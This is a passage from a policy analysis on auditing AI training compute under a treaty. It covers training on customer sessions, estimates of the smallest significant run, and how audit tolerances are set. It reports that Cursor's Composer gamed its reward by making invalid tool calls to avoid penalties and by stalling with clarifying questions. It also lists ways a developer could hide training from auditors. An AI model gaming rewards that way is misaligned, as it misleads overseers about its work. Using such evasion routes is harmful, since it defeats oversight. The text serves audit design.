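A developer that trains on customer sessions can skip the generation stage of the example run. It can also skip the scoring pass if it saved each token's probability when the model wrote its answers. *MOLT* (2026) describes training software in which a server between the agent and the model records each token and its probability as the model generates it. The server works with agents that use OpenAI's or Anthropic's ordinary software.

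The table keeps the earlier assumptions of 5% utilization for generation and 35% for scoring and training.

| Rollouts used in training | FLOP | Chip-hours | Share of original chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated for the run | 4.9 × 10^22 | 85,800 | 100% |
| Customer sessions, probabilities recalculated | 3.9 × 10^22 | 31,200 | 36% |
| Customer sessions, probabilities stored | 2.95 × 10^22 | 23,400 | 27% |
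| A quarter of those sessions | 7.4 × 10^21 | 5,900 | 7% |
| A tenth of those sessions | 2.95 × 10^21 | 2,300 | 3% |

With stored probabilities, the run still needs 60% of its original operations but only 27% of its chip-hours, because it skips generation, which uses chips inefficiently. A limit of 20,000 chip-hours on each experimental model would have stopped the original run, but a developer that trained on a quarter of the sessions would stay well below it.

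A busy service quickly produces enough text for a training run. The invented facility sends its customers 3.24 trillion tokens a month, so in about a day and a half it produces the 164 billion that the example run needs.

Real sessions could need more training compute than the table shows. The training pass has to process the customer's files and the tools' results as well as the model's own tokens, and the facility's customers send 3.3 tokens for every one they receive. If the pass had to process all of that input, it would take about 101,000 chip-hours, more than the original run. The true figure is probably lower, because much of the input is likely to be earlier conversation that the customer's software resends with each request, and the developer would need to process that only once per session.

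Rewards can take compute too. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a judge model reads each answer and what came next, such as the user's reply or an error message. The judge rates the answer as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, such as telling the agent to check a file first, the judge also writes a hint. The software then trains the model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen the hint.

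In the example run, the large judge model described earlier would add about 35,000 chip-hours per vote. This compute might not stand out in the accounts, because safety monitors also read customers' conversations and write verdicts on them. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need to see where the verdicts went.

### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the clearest accounts of this kind of training. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns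 to suggest an edit only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The newly trained version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The basic method is easy to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction that adds a small reporting feature to an existing code editor plug-in. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else or ten seconds pass. There is no judge model, so the reward uses almost no compute.

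Tab only predicts edits, but Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code. The post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

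Jackson and colleagues don't say how much compute a cycle takes. If a cycle trained on 5 billion tokens, and Composer had 30 billion active parameters like the theorem prover, it would need about 710 chip-hours. An auditor might ignore a job that small, but 144 five-hour cycles fit into a month, and together they would take about 103,000 chip-hours, more than the whole example run. The auditor therefore has to add up the compute of all the cycles along the chain of checkpoints.

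Training on users' corrections can take even less compute. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training the code-completion model in CodeBuddy, a programming assistant used at Tencent Cloud. After the model makes a suggestion, the software waits until the programmer moves on and saves the code that ended up in that spot. It then trains the model to write that code directly. This is supervised training on good answers instead of reinforcement learning, but the customers still supply the data. Over five months of improvements to the method, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

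The main training set had 50,000 examples. CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, averaging 273 requests each, so the set was equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests. If each example were 1,000 tokens long, one training pass over the set with this 6.7-billion-parameter model would take less than two hours on a single chip of the kind in the example run. This estimate excludes the compute used by the language models that trimmed and checked the examples, and by all the trials over the five months. Even so, no facility-wide balance could detect a job of that size.

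Some reports describe a different practice, generating rollouts on chips that also serve customers. Fireworks' *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* reports that the company, which runs models for other developers, did this while spreading the training of Composer 2 over three or four clusters around the world. A Cursor researcher quoted by Fireworks said that rollout generation increased when customer traffic was low. Those rollouts used chips that customers had left free, so they should appear in the ledger as internal inference. Fireworks also describes production inference as "reused" for reinforcement learning, which could mean shared chips or the customers' actual sessions. An auditor would have to ask which, because only shared chips would add generation time that could appear in the accounts.

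### Why customer sessions are difficult to learn from

The usual math of reinforcement learning assumes that the model being updated also made the attempts. After one update, the saved sessions come from an older version of the model. Jain says this is why Cursor gave users a new version of Tab every 1.5 to 2 hours.

A developer can partly correct for the age of its data by comparing each token's current probability with the one stored at generation. If the model gave a token a 20% chance at generation and now gives it 30%, the update multiplies that token's effect by 1.5. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report on agentic models, describes software that keeps the original probabilities for this purpose. The correction becomes unreliable as the current model grows more different from the one that generated the data. If each of 100 tokens in an answer has become 5% more likely, the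 whole answer is about 130 times as likely as before. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Customers also rarely ask for 16 attempts at the same task. GRPO learns by comparing attempts, so a developer with one attempt per task needs another way to judge whether a reward was better than expected. Fixed reward values like Tab's can work for simple suggestions. A critic network is more general, but one as large as the model would add about 31,200 chip-hours to the example run. The developer could also generate eight answers to each request and show the customer one. An auditor has a good chance of noticing this, because the seven hidden answers would use serving time without appearing in the tokens customers received.

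Users' reactions are also poor measures of quality. Someone might ignore a good suggestion because they were interrupted, or keep bad code because it works for now. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code that programmers leave behind may be a quick compromise. Jackson and colleagues call their reward noisy and say they need large batches to make progress.

Models can learn to exploit these rewards too. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

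Privacy terms limit the supply of sessions. On 24 April 2026 GitHub began training on the inputs and outputs of people using the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of its Copilot assistant, unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes business customers, whose contracts forbid it, and code stored in private repositories, but allows training on prompts and snippets from people working in those repositories. GitHub had some reason to expect a benefit, because training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. A developer willing to break an AI treaty might also ignore its privacy terms, but it would risk lawsuits from its customers as well.

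For now, live sessions seem to supplement simulated tasks rather than replace them. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Real sessions do have an advantage, because a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently during training as a result, as Cursor's Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

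None of the published gains shows that a developer could turn a narrow tool into a general agent this way. Wang and colleagues tested their personal agent only with simulated users, and the other results concern programming. The product also limits what a model can learn from its sessions. People send theorems to a theorem prover, so their sessions would be of little use for training an agent. A company that still serves an older general assistant has much more useful sessions, which include many kinds of real tasks and users' reactions to the results.

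### What an auditor can still check

The training pass is the only necessary part of this method that adds to the compute accounts. It is easy to miss because it would take 23,400 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the invented facility's monthly capacity, and the unexplained remainder of 200,000 chip-hours could include eight such runs. Sensors that recognise weight updates can help if the rule prohibits all training on certain chips, but if it permits some training, the auditor mostly has to trace the data.

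Dean and Larsen's proposed ledger has a field for whether customer inference feeds into training. Their definition covers customer output that the company paraphrases before training on it, so rewording a transcript would not change the correct entry. Their example disclosure gives this category 2% of compute. In the invented facility, that would be 144,000 chip-hours, enough to generate the rollouts for two and a half runs like the example run.

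This field also allows a limited compute check. The auditor can add up the tokens in the marked sessions, calculate the compute needed to train on them at 6N FLOP per token, and compare the result with the compute used by the training jobs that list those sessions as data. If the marked sessions contain 16 billion tokens but the jobs used enough compute for 160 billion, the developer may have made ten passes over them or used sessions it didn't mark. Re-running a few training steps with the declared data would help show which happened, because different data should produce different weights.

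The developer fills in the field and may decide to train on a session months after recording it. The ledger should therefore allow dated changes to the entry and require the developer to list the sessions each training job used. Even then, the check only covers declared jobs. If a developer leaves the field blank and hides the training job among its experiments, the tokens and chip-hours that the auditor can see will still match.

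Weight updates on the serving chips provide separate evidence. A developer that wants fresh sessions has to release new versions every few hours. Monitoring for large data transfers may miss these updates, because a developer can send only the changes in the weights, as Fireworks does, and these are much smaller than a full copy. Checking the fingerprint of the weights at random times would be better, since even a tiny change to the weights alters it.

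Frequent weight updates can have harmless explanations. Many services use a small draft model to predict the next few tokens, which the main model checks. *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) describes retraining such a draft model continuously on live requests and sending new weights to the servers. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a ranking model that learns from users' actions and updates its serving copy every ten minutes. The auditor should therefore take separate fingerprints for each model on a server. As with ordinary rollouts, a developer could avoid frequent updates by training on saved sessions in one large batch.

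Session storage is a weaker sign. At eight bytes for each token and its probability, the example run would take up about 1.3 terabytes and fit on one ordinary drive. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep sessions, such as investigating misuse. Deleting the stored probabilities would hardly prevent training, because a developer could use the old weights, if it kept them, to recalculate the probabilities in about 7,800 chip-hours. Records of which programs read the session store would be more useful, provided the developer couldn't alter the records or copy the sessions elsewhere.

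Rules that push companies towards serving customers would make these data checks more important. The AI Futures Project suggests that a temporary pause on improving frontier models could require companies to spend all their compute on inference. The invented facility would produce enough customer tokens in each month of such a pause for about 20 training runs the size of the example. A developer could start training on those tokens the day the pause ended, unless the rule also covered saved sessions.

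## Finding the smallest training run that would matter

An auditor who finds 20,000 unexplained chip-hours needs to know what a developer could have done with them. The opening section assumed a forbidden run would need a million chip-hours, and later sections used an example run of 85,800. Both figures are made up. Published training runs suggest that a developer can noticeably improve an agent with far less.

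The auditor needs to estimate the smallest significant run, which is the least undeclared training that would give a model a capability the rule forbids. If it is 500,000 chip-hours, the invented facility's unexplained remainder of 200,000 chip-hours is too small to contain such a run in any single month. If it is 5,000, the remainder could contain 40 such runs.

### Defining the run

The answer depends on which model the developer starts with and how much better that model has to become. The auditor therefore has to specify:

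- the starting model, which could be one of the developer's own checkpoints or a model that anyone can download
- a set of tasks that represents the forbidden capability, and that the developer has not trained on
- the gain, meaning the difference between the starting model's score and the score that would break the rule
- how the model takes the test, including its tools and its number of attempts

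A complete question might be how many H100-hours it would take to train the theorem prover's base model from 20% to 50% success on 200 office-computer tasks, with one attempt per task. The auditor would ask this about every starting model the developer could obtain, and use the lowest answer.

The number of attempts an agent makes at a task can matter as much as its training. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that solved 42% of its test tasks with one attempt at each. When the developers let it make 16 attempts at each task and used tests and other models to choose the best one, it solved 59%, with no further training of the agent itself.

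### A curve that relates compute to performance

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on how reinforcement learning improves with compute. The researchers used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, including 100,000 hours on a single run. They mostly trained models to solve mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. They call their training method ScaleRL.

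They found that this curve fitted the results well:

score after C chip-hours = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B controls how sharply the score rises around that point.

An auditor can rearrange the formula to find the compute needed for a given gain. If g is the gain that would break the rule and G is the whole possible gain, A − R₀, then:

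C = C_mid × (g ÷ (G − g))^(1/B)

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 4,000 chip-hours and B at 2.

| Score that would break the rule | Gain in points | Chip-hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10 | 2,300 |
| 40% | 20 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 30 | 6,900 |
| 58% | 38 | 17,400 |
| 60% or more | 40 or more | Out of reach with this model, data and method |

The size of the smallest training run that would matter depends heavily on the choice of forbidden score, because going from 50% to 58% takes more compute than gaining the first 30 points.

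The curve predicted large runs well. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the score levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data. Repeating a smaller run three times suggested an error of about two points in the ceiling.

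The curve is least useful for small runs, which are the ones an auditor most needs to understand. The researchers excluded roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours when fitting it, because scores rise quickly in that period and don't follow the curve. A small secret run might fall entirely within that period.

The curve also applies to only one model and one set of training data, so the auditor would need to fit a new one whenever either changed. It predicts scores on problems similar to the training problems, which may not match progress on other tasks. When the researchers updated the model on small batches, its scores on separate benchmarks stalled while its score on the held-back problems kept rising. They tested some coding as well as mathematics, but left agentic training to future work.

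They also found that some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. A developer planning a huge run would avoid those methods. An auditor should still pay attention to them, because a developer trying to keep a secret run small would want the fastest early gains.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a reference point

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, was an early public example of a model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The ScaleRL researchers report that this training used 100,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. According to an Epoch AI essay, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps.

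Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, about five times the other estimate of 3.75%. The 3.75% matches a comparison of chip-hours, with 100,000 for reinforcement learning and the roughly 2.66 million that DeepSeek reported for pre-training. If Epoch AI was comparing FLOP, the disagreement is harder to explain, because reinforcement learning usually does less arithmetic per chip-hour, so its share of FLOP should be lower than 3.75%. The 100,000 figure is more useful for an audit that counts chip-hours.

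But the R1-Zero run shows only how much compute DeepSeek used, and the company had no reason to stop at the smallest run that would work. Every published run is an upper limit on the compute its result required. The R1-Zero run is also old, and the starting models of 2026 have often had reasoning training already, so a developer could skip much of what R1-Zero had to learn.

### Published agentic runs

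Agentic training has been studied most openly in software engineering, where tests can score an attempt automatically. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent reads a description of the problem, explores the code and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, for 80 steps. Each step used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, so a run used only 10,240 rollouts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained two models from the older Qwen3 family on 64 and 128 chips, and each run took six to eight days. DeepSWE also started from a Qwen3 model and took six days on 64 chips.

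INTELLECT-3, an open model from Prime Intellect, was a much larger project. The company used 512 chips over two months, but that time included supervised training and many ablations as well as reinforcement learning.

| Run | Starting model | Chip-hours | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | 168–401 | 57.2% before, 60.2–62.6% after |
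| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3-14B | 9,200–12,300 (A100) | 31.0–34.7% after |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 18,400–24,600 (A100) | 34.4–35.5% after |
| Together AI, July 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 9,200 (H100) | 23% before, 42% after |
| Prime Intellect, 2025 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | At most 740,000 (H200), for the whole project | – |

Except in the first row, the chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the running time. The score for Zhang and colleagues covers 397 of the 500 problems, because they used another 100 to choose between checkpoints. INTELLECT-3 has no before-and-after comparison here, because the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* compares the model's scores with those of GLM-4.5-Air, another company's finished version of the same base model.

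Wu and colleagues used A100s, which are older and slower than H100s. By peak 16-bit arithmetic, an A100-hour is worth about a third of an H100-hour, so their larger run comes to roughly 6,000 to 8,000 H100-hours. That is not far below the compute used for DeepSWE, which started from the same model and trained on a similar selection of tasks but scored about seven points higher. Some of this difference may come from the test, since DeepSWE could take up to 100 steps on each problem and Wu and colleagues' agents only 50. An auditor should base the estimate on the best result anyone has achieved with a given amount of compute, because a determined developer could copy it.

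Given these figures, some of the safeguards in earlier sections look too generous. DeepSWE would have fallen well under the limit of 20,000 chip-hours on each experimental model. The invented facility's monthly remainder could contain 21 runs like DeepSWE. A developer could split one of Zhang and colleagues' runs into five jobs of under 100 chip-hours each, which would keep it off the register of experiments.

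Counting only the successful run leaves out the compute used on other attempts. Together AI also tried reinforcement learning on four versions of the model that had first been trained on Claude's outputs, and none improved after 100 steps. Two other collections of tasks gave only limited gains. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison needed 12 runs, or between 2,000 and 4,800 chip-hours. But they published their task sets and methods, so the next developer could get the same result without repeating the comparison.

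### Gains that carry over to other tasks

A rule against general agents mainly targets abilities that extend beyond the training tasks. A model that gets better at fixing Python projects may be no better at running an office computer. The table compares gains, in percentage points, on tasks close to the training tasks and on less familiar ones.

| Training | Familiar tasks | Less familiar tasks |
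| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, original tasks | +3.0 | −0.2 (SWE-bench Pro) |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected tasks | +5.4 | +2.4 (SWE-bench Pro) |
| Wu and colleagues, 14B model, from step 270 to step 400 | +1.1 | −0.8 (SWE-bench-Live), −0.4 (Terminal-Bench) |

SWE-bench Pro used different programming languages from Zhang and colleagues' training, and different software to connect the model to its tools. Terminal-Bench gives an agent varied command-line tasks. Most of the score differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Zhang and colleagues' scores typically varied by one to two points between runs on the same tasks.

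The two rows for Zhang and colleagues used the same number of tasks and rollouts. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the original tasks had faulty tests. In one, the problem description required a warning message without specifying the wording, but the hidden test accepted only one exact wording. Training on such a task rewards a model for guessing the wording. After they repaired or removed the faulty tasks they found, the model's gains carried over to SWE-bench Pro, which had not happened before. An auditor therefore can't determine from chip-hours alone how much general ability a run produced.

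They used two frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find the faulty tests. A developer could buy that help without using any of its own chip-hours.

Training a model as a permitted tool can also make it better as a forbidden agent. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training a model to repair code without acting as an agent. The prompt contained the relevant parts of the program, the model wrote a fix, and another model judged it. The training took 40 to 50 steps of 2,048 rollouts. It raised the model's SWE-bench Verified score from 41.9% to 44.3% in the format used in training, and from 49.8% to 50.8% when the model worked as an agent. The one-point gain as an agent is small, but a developer would get it from an honestly declared run.

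None of these studies trained a general agent or tested for one. They provide evidence about coding agents, so an auditor who cares about wider autonomy would need to measure it separately.

### The case for a low estimate

Small runs could be enough if the starting model already has most of the skill and training only makes it more reliable. Reinforcement learning with GRPO gives some support to this idea, because the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. It has to succeed occasionally before training can make success more common. Together AI found that the task collections that worked poorly for DeepSWE often contained problems the model failed on every attempt.

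Zhang and colleagues also cite a result in which random rewards raised some models' mathematics scores. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the models must have had abilities they weren't fully using.

Epoch AI argues that reasoning training currently improves a model much more per FLOP than further pre-training. Its main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%. Epoch AI thinks the additional training probably used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o. It says how well this training works depends on having a strong pre-trained model.

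The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1-high was built on GPT-4o, and Epoch AI had to estimate the extra compute. The reasoning model also uses more compute when it answers, so some of the improvement comes from inference rather than training. Even 10% of a frontier model's pre-training is a lot of compute. If pre-training took 30 million chip-hours, 10% would be 3 million, which an auditor should be able to find.

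The low figures for coding agents are stronger evidence because they include chip-hours. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other agents, includes a task that allows 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 chips, or 48 chip-hours, to train a model as a coding agent.

### The case for a high estimate

A training run can produce a modest benchmark gain without producing a frontier agent. After about 10,000 A100-hours of training, Wu and colleagues' best 14-billion-parameter model solved 8.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, report that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% on the same benchmark, and they credit reinforcement learning with a major part of that score.

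Leading developers also appear to get steady gains from much longer training. Microsoft AI (2026) says reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model sustained log-linear improvement, meaning that each equal gain in performance required multiplying compute by the same factor. If every doubling of compute added three points, a 15-point gain would require 32 times as much compute. The ScaleRL paper cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and its successor, o3.

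Training also requires environments. Each step of Wu and colleagues' training needed up to 512 separate environments running at once, and DeepSWE's rollouts at first overloaded the software that managed them. *SWE-Universe* (2026) built coding environments on a very large scale and used them to raise a 30-billion-parameter model's score from about 32% to 42% on a benchmark covering several programming languages. Developing an agent that can handle many kinds of work would presumably require environments for each kind, as well as experiments, which usually use more compute than the final run.

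These are good reasons to think that building a frontier agent from a weak model takes a lot of compute, but they apply less to a developer that already has a strong model. The gap between 8.2% and 74.6% partly reflects differences in size, pre-training and software, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning a developer would need to get from one score to the other. The developer under audit may also have built general agents before the rule took effect, and could still have the checkpoints, environments and results from that work.

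An auditor should therefore assume a low figure when the rule forbids abilities that existing models nearly have. If the rule forbids agents well beyond anything that exists, no starting model is close to them, so the higher figure is more plausible. The auditor would then be extrapolating beyond all the published evidence and should give the estimate a wide margin.

### How the threshold falls

In July 2025, Together AI used 9,200 H100-hours to bring a 32-billion-parameter model to 42% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, is less than a third of that size and scored 57% before Zhang and colleagues trained it. If a rule treated a training run as significant when its model reached 42%, the smallest significant run would have fallen from at most 9,200 H100-hours to zero in seven months. The two teams used different software and slightly different sets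 of problems, and newer models may have seen some of the solutions in their training data, but those differences seem unlikely to account for the whole change.

Starting with a larger model can also reduce the compute needed. In the ScaleRL study, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

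Better methods have a similar effect:

- Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the ceiling on ScaleRL's held-back problems from 52% to 61%. A score of 55% had been impossible at any budget, and a small change in software put it within reach.
- Wu and colleagues had the model compare its own failed attempts and gave a little extra reward to the better ones. This made training about 20% slower, but 270 steps produced a higher SWE-bench Verified score than 400 steps of ordinary training. If time per step was otherwise constant, the better result took about a fifth less time.
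- Yang and colleagues merged two checkpoints from a finished run and gained about two points on average across nine mathematics benchmarks. Each merge took about 40 seconds on one chip.

With a merge like this, a developer could keep every training run just below the forbidden score and cross it afterwards.

The curve shows how such changes combine. Suppose a rule sets the threshold at 50%. The invented model that started at 20% needed 6,900 chip-hours to reach it. A new model that starts at 40% and has a ceiling of 70%, with the same C_mid and B, would need 2,800. A method that halves C_mid would reduce this to 1,400. Faster software would reduce the chip-hours further without changing how the model learns.

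### Measuring and updating it

The auditor can estimate the current figure by trying to train a forbidden agent from each plausible starting model, saving checkpoints and noting when one first reaches the forbidden score. *Singularity-Bench* offers a rough template, with a fixed starting model, a fixed compute budget and test problems that the trainee never sees. Several teams should attempt the task independently, because a single team might choose a poor method and report a figure that is too high.

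This experiment could produce the system that the rule is meant to prevent. The danger is small for a modest coding agent but may be unacceptable for a powerful general agent. In that case, the auditor could stop well below the forbidden score and extrapolate with a fitted curve, or test weaker models and estimate how the compute changes with the starting score. Both methods would add uncertainty, and the ScaleRL results help little in extrapolating the earliest part of agentic training.

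The auditor should also allow for methods the developer has not published. If the best team needs 6,000 chip-hours and the auditor thinks the developer could be three times as efficient, the working figure should be 2,000. There is no good public evidence for the size of this allowance, so the auditor should state it openly and adjust it as inspectors learn more about the developer's methods.

The auditor should repeat the measurement whenever the developer finishes a stronger checkpoint, a much better open model appears, or someone publishes a better method or a useful new collection of tasks. Scheduled reviews alone are not enough, because a single release can make the old figure useless. If the new figure is lower, it should apply from the day the developer could first have used the improvement, which for its own models may be months before their release. The auditor would then recheck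 any gaps in that period's accounts that had seemed too small to matter.

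## Setting the tolerance between missed violations and false alarms

Even if an auditor has a good estimate of the smallest significant run, a reconciliation may be too imprecise to detect a run that small. Suppose the job records show that the example run took 95,000 chip-hours instead of the expected 85,800. The extra 9,200 chip-hours are about as many as Together AI used to train its coding agent, DeepSWE. But the auditor may have overestimated how fast the chips generate rollouts.

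The auditor has to choose a tolerance, the discrepancy above which they investigate. If the tolerance is too low, they will spend their time investigating honest developers, and if it is too high, they will miss violations. To choose the tolerance, they need to know how large an error to expect in the discrepancy.

### How errors combine

The standard error measures the typical size of an estimate's error. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% fall within two.

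The expected chip-hours for the example run depend mainly on three estimates: the speed of generation, the speed of scoring and training, and the number of tokens. If the errors in these estimates are independent, the auditor can combine their effects on the total by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

combined standard error = √(a² + b² + c²)

The result is smaller than a plain sum because independent errors partly cancel. The table applies this to two invented cases. The auditor bases the rough estimate on published figures for similar software, and the careful one on timing samples of the work on the developer's own chips.

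| Estimate | Rough: error | Rough: effect on total | Careful: error | Careful: effect on total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of generation | 37% | 23.5% | 6% | 3.8% |
| Speed of scoring and training | 20% | 7.3% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Number of tokens | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Combined | – | 25% | – | 5% |

The combined error depends mostly on the largest individual error. In the rough estimate, counting the tokens perfectly would hardly change the combined error, so the auditor should focus on measuring the generation speed.

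The table assumes the measured chip-hours are exact. If they came from sensors with a standard error of 5%, the careful estimate's combined error would rise from 5% to about 7%. The relative error also grows when the auditor subtracts one reading from another. Suppose a building used 10 megawatt-hours, with an error of 2%, and its cooling and other equipment used 3, with an error of 10%. The chips then used 7, with an error of about 5%. Baker and colleagues point out that metering the chips alone avoids this subtraction. But precise readings for each chip may require thousands of sensors and changes to the servers' design, while a few standard meters can cover a whole building.

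The normal distribution is only a rough approximation when errors are large. Generation in the example run would take 15,600 fewer chip-hours at 7% utilization than at 5%, but 36,400 more at 3%. Honest runs could therefore exceed a tolerance based on the normal distribution more often than the auditor intended. When the estimate is rough, it would be better to simulate many plausible combinations of speeds and token counts and see how the totals vary.

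### The smallest excess an audit can detect

The auditor chooses how often to accept a false alarm, which is an investigation of an honest run, and how often to accept a miss. These two rates and the standard error determine how much hidden compute the check can find:

1. If the developer hid nothing, the discrepancy varies around zero. To limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor sets the tolerance at 1.645 standard errors, because normally distributed errors exceed that level 5% of the time.
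2. If the developer hid some work, the discrepancy varies around the hidden amount. The auditor misses the work whenever an error brings the discrepancy below the tolerance.
3. To limit misses to 5%, the hidden amount has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the tolerance.

This gives a general formula, in which z is the number of standard errors that matches each chosen rate:

smallest detectable excess = (z for false alarms + z for misses) × standard error

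With both rates at 5%, the sum of the two z values is 3.29. The rough estimate has a standard error of 21,450 chip-hours, so the tolerance is 35,300 and the smallest detectable excess is about 70,600, or 82% of the example run. The careful estimate has a standard error of 4,290 chip-hours, so the tolerance is 7,100 and the smallest detectable excess is about 14,100, or 16% of the run.

A developer who hides less than the detectable amount of compute could still trigger an investigation by chance. Hiding exactly the tolerance would trigger one half the time.

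| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Sum of z values | Detectable excess, careful estimate | Detectable excess, rough estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5% | 2.49 | 10,700 | 53,300 |
| 5% | 5% | 3.29 | 14,100 | 70,600 |
| 1% | 5% | 3.97 | 17,000 | 85,200 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4.74 | 20,300 | 101,600 |

Making false alarms 50 times rarer raises the smallest detectable excess by only 44%. Replacing the rough estimate with the careful one reduces that excess by a factor of five, so improving the measurements helps more than changing the error rates.

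The auditor can also use the formula in reverse to find how precise the check has to be. If the smallest significant run takes 9,200 chip-hours, the standard error must be no more than 2,800 chip-hours, or 3.3% of the example run. If it takes 400 chip-hours, like some of the published coding-agent runs, the standard error must be no more than 0.14%. Ordinary day-to-day differences in speed could be larger than that, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as the scoring code and checkpoints.

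### Errors that repeat in every run

If a developer trains many models under the same rule, random errors can cancel over time because they differ from run to run. A shared error, such as one from a benchmark that ran too slowly, does not cancel because it affects every run in the same direction.

Suppose the careful estimate's 5% error combines a random error of 4% and a shared error of 3% in quadrature. The table shows what happens if the developer repeats the example run, with the false-alarm and miss rates both at 5%.

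| Number of runs | Random error, chip-hours | Shared error, chip-hours | Combined, as a share of expected total | Smallest detectable excess, chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,400 | 2,600 | 5.0% | 14,100 |
| 25 | 17,200 | 64,400 | 3.1% | 219,000 |
| 100 | 34,300 | 257,400 | 3.0% | 854,000 |

The random error grows only with the square root of the number of runs, so for 100 runs it is ten times as large as for one. But the shared error grows in proportion to the number of runs, so the combined error never falls below 3%, however many runs the auditor adds. Over 100 runs, the developer could hide nearly ten extra runs before the check would reliably detect them.

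Shared errors can have ordinary causes. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. If an auditor ran every benchmark at night, when the air is cooler and the chips may run slightly faster, the same error would enter the expected compute for every run.

Comparing runs with each other removes much of the error caused by a wrong benchmark, because error shared by two runs cancels when the auditor subtracts one run's discrepancy from the other's. One padded run among 25 honest ones might therefore stand out even if the benchmark was wrong. But if the developer padded every run by the same percentage, the comparison would show nothing unusual. To reduce the shared error, the auditor needs estimates that don't depend on the benchmark, such as a theoretical calculation of the best possible speed.

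### What nuclear inspectors do

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check that nobody has diverted plutonium or uranium to weapons. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2022), describes how the accounting works:

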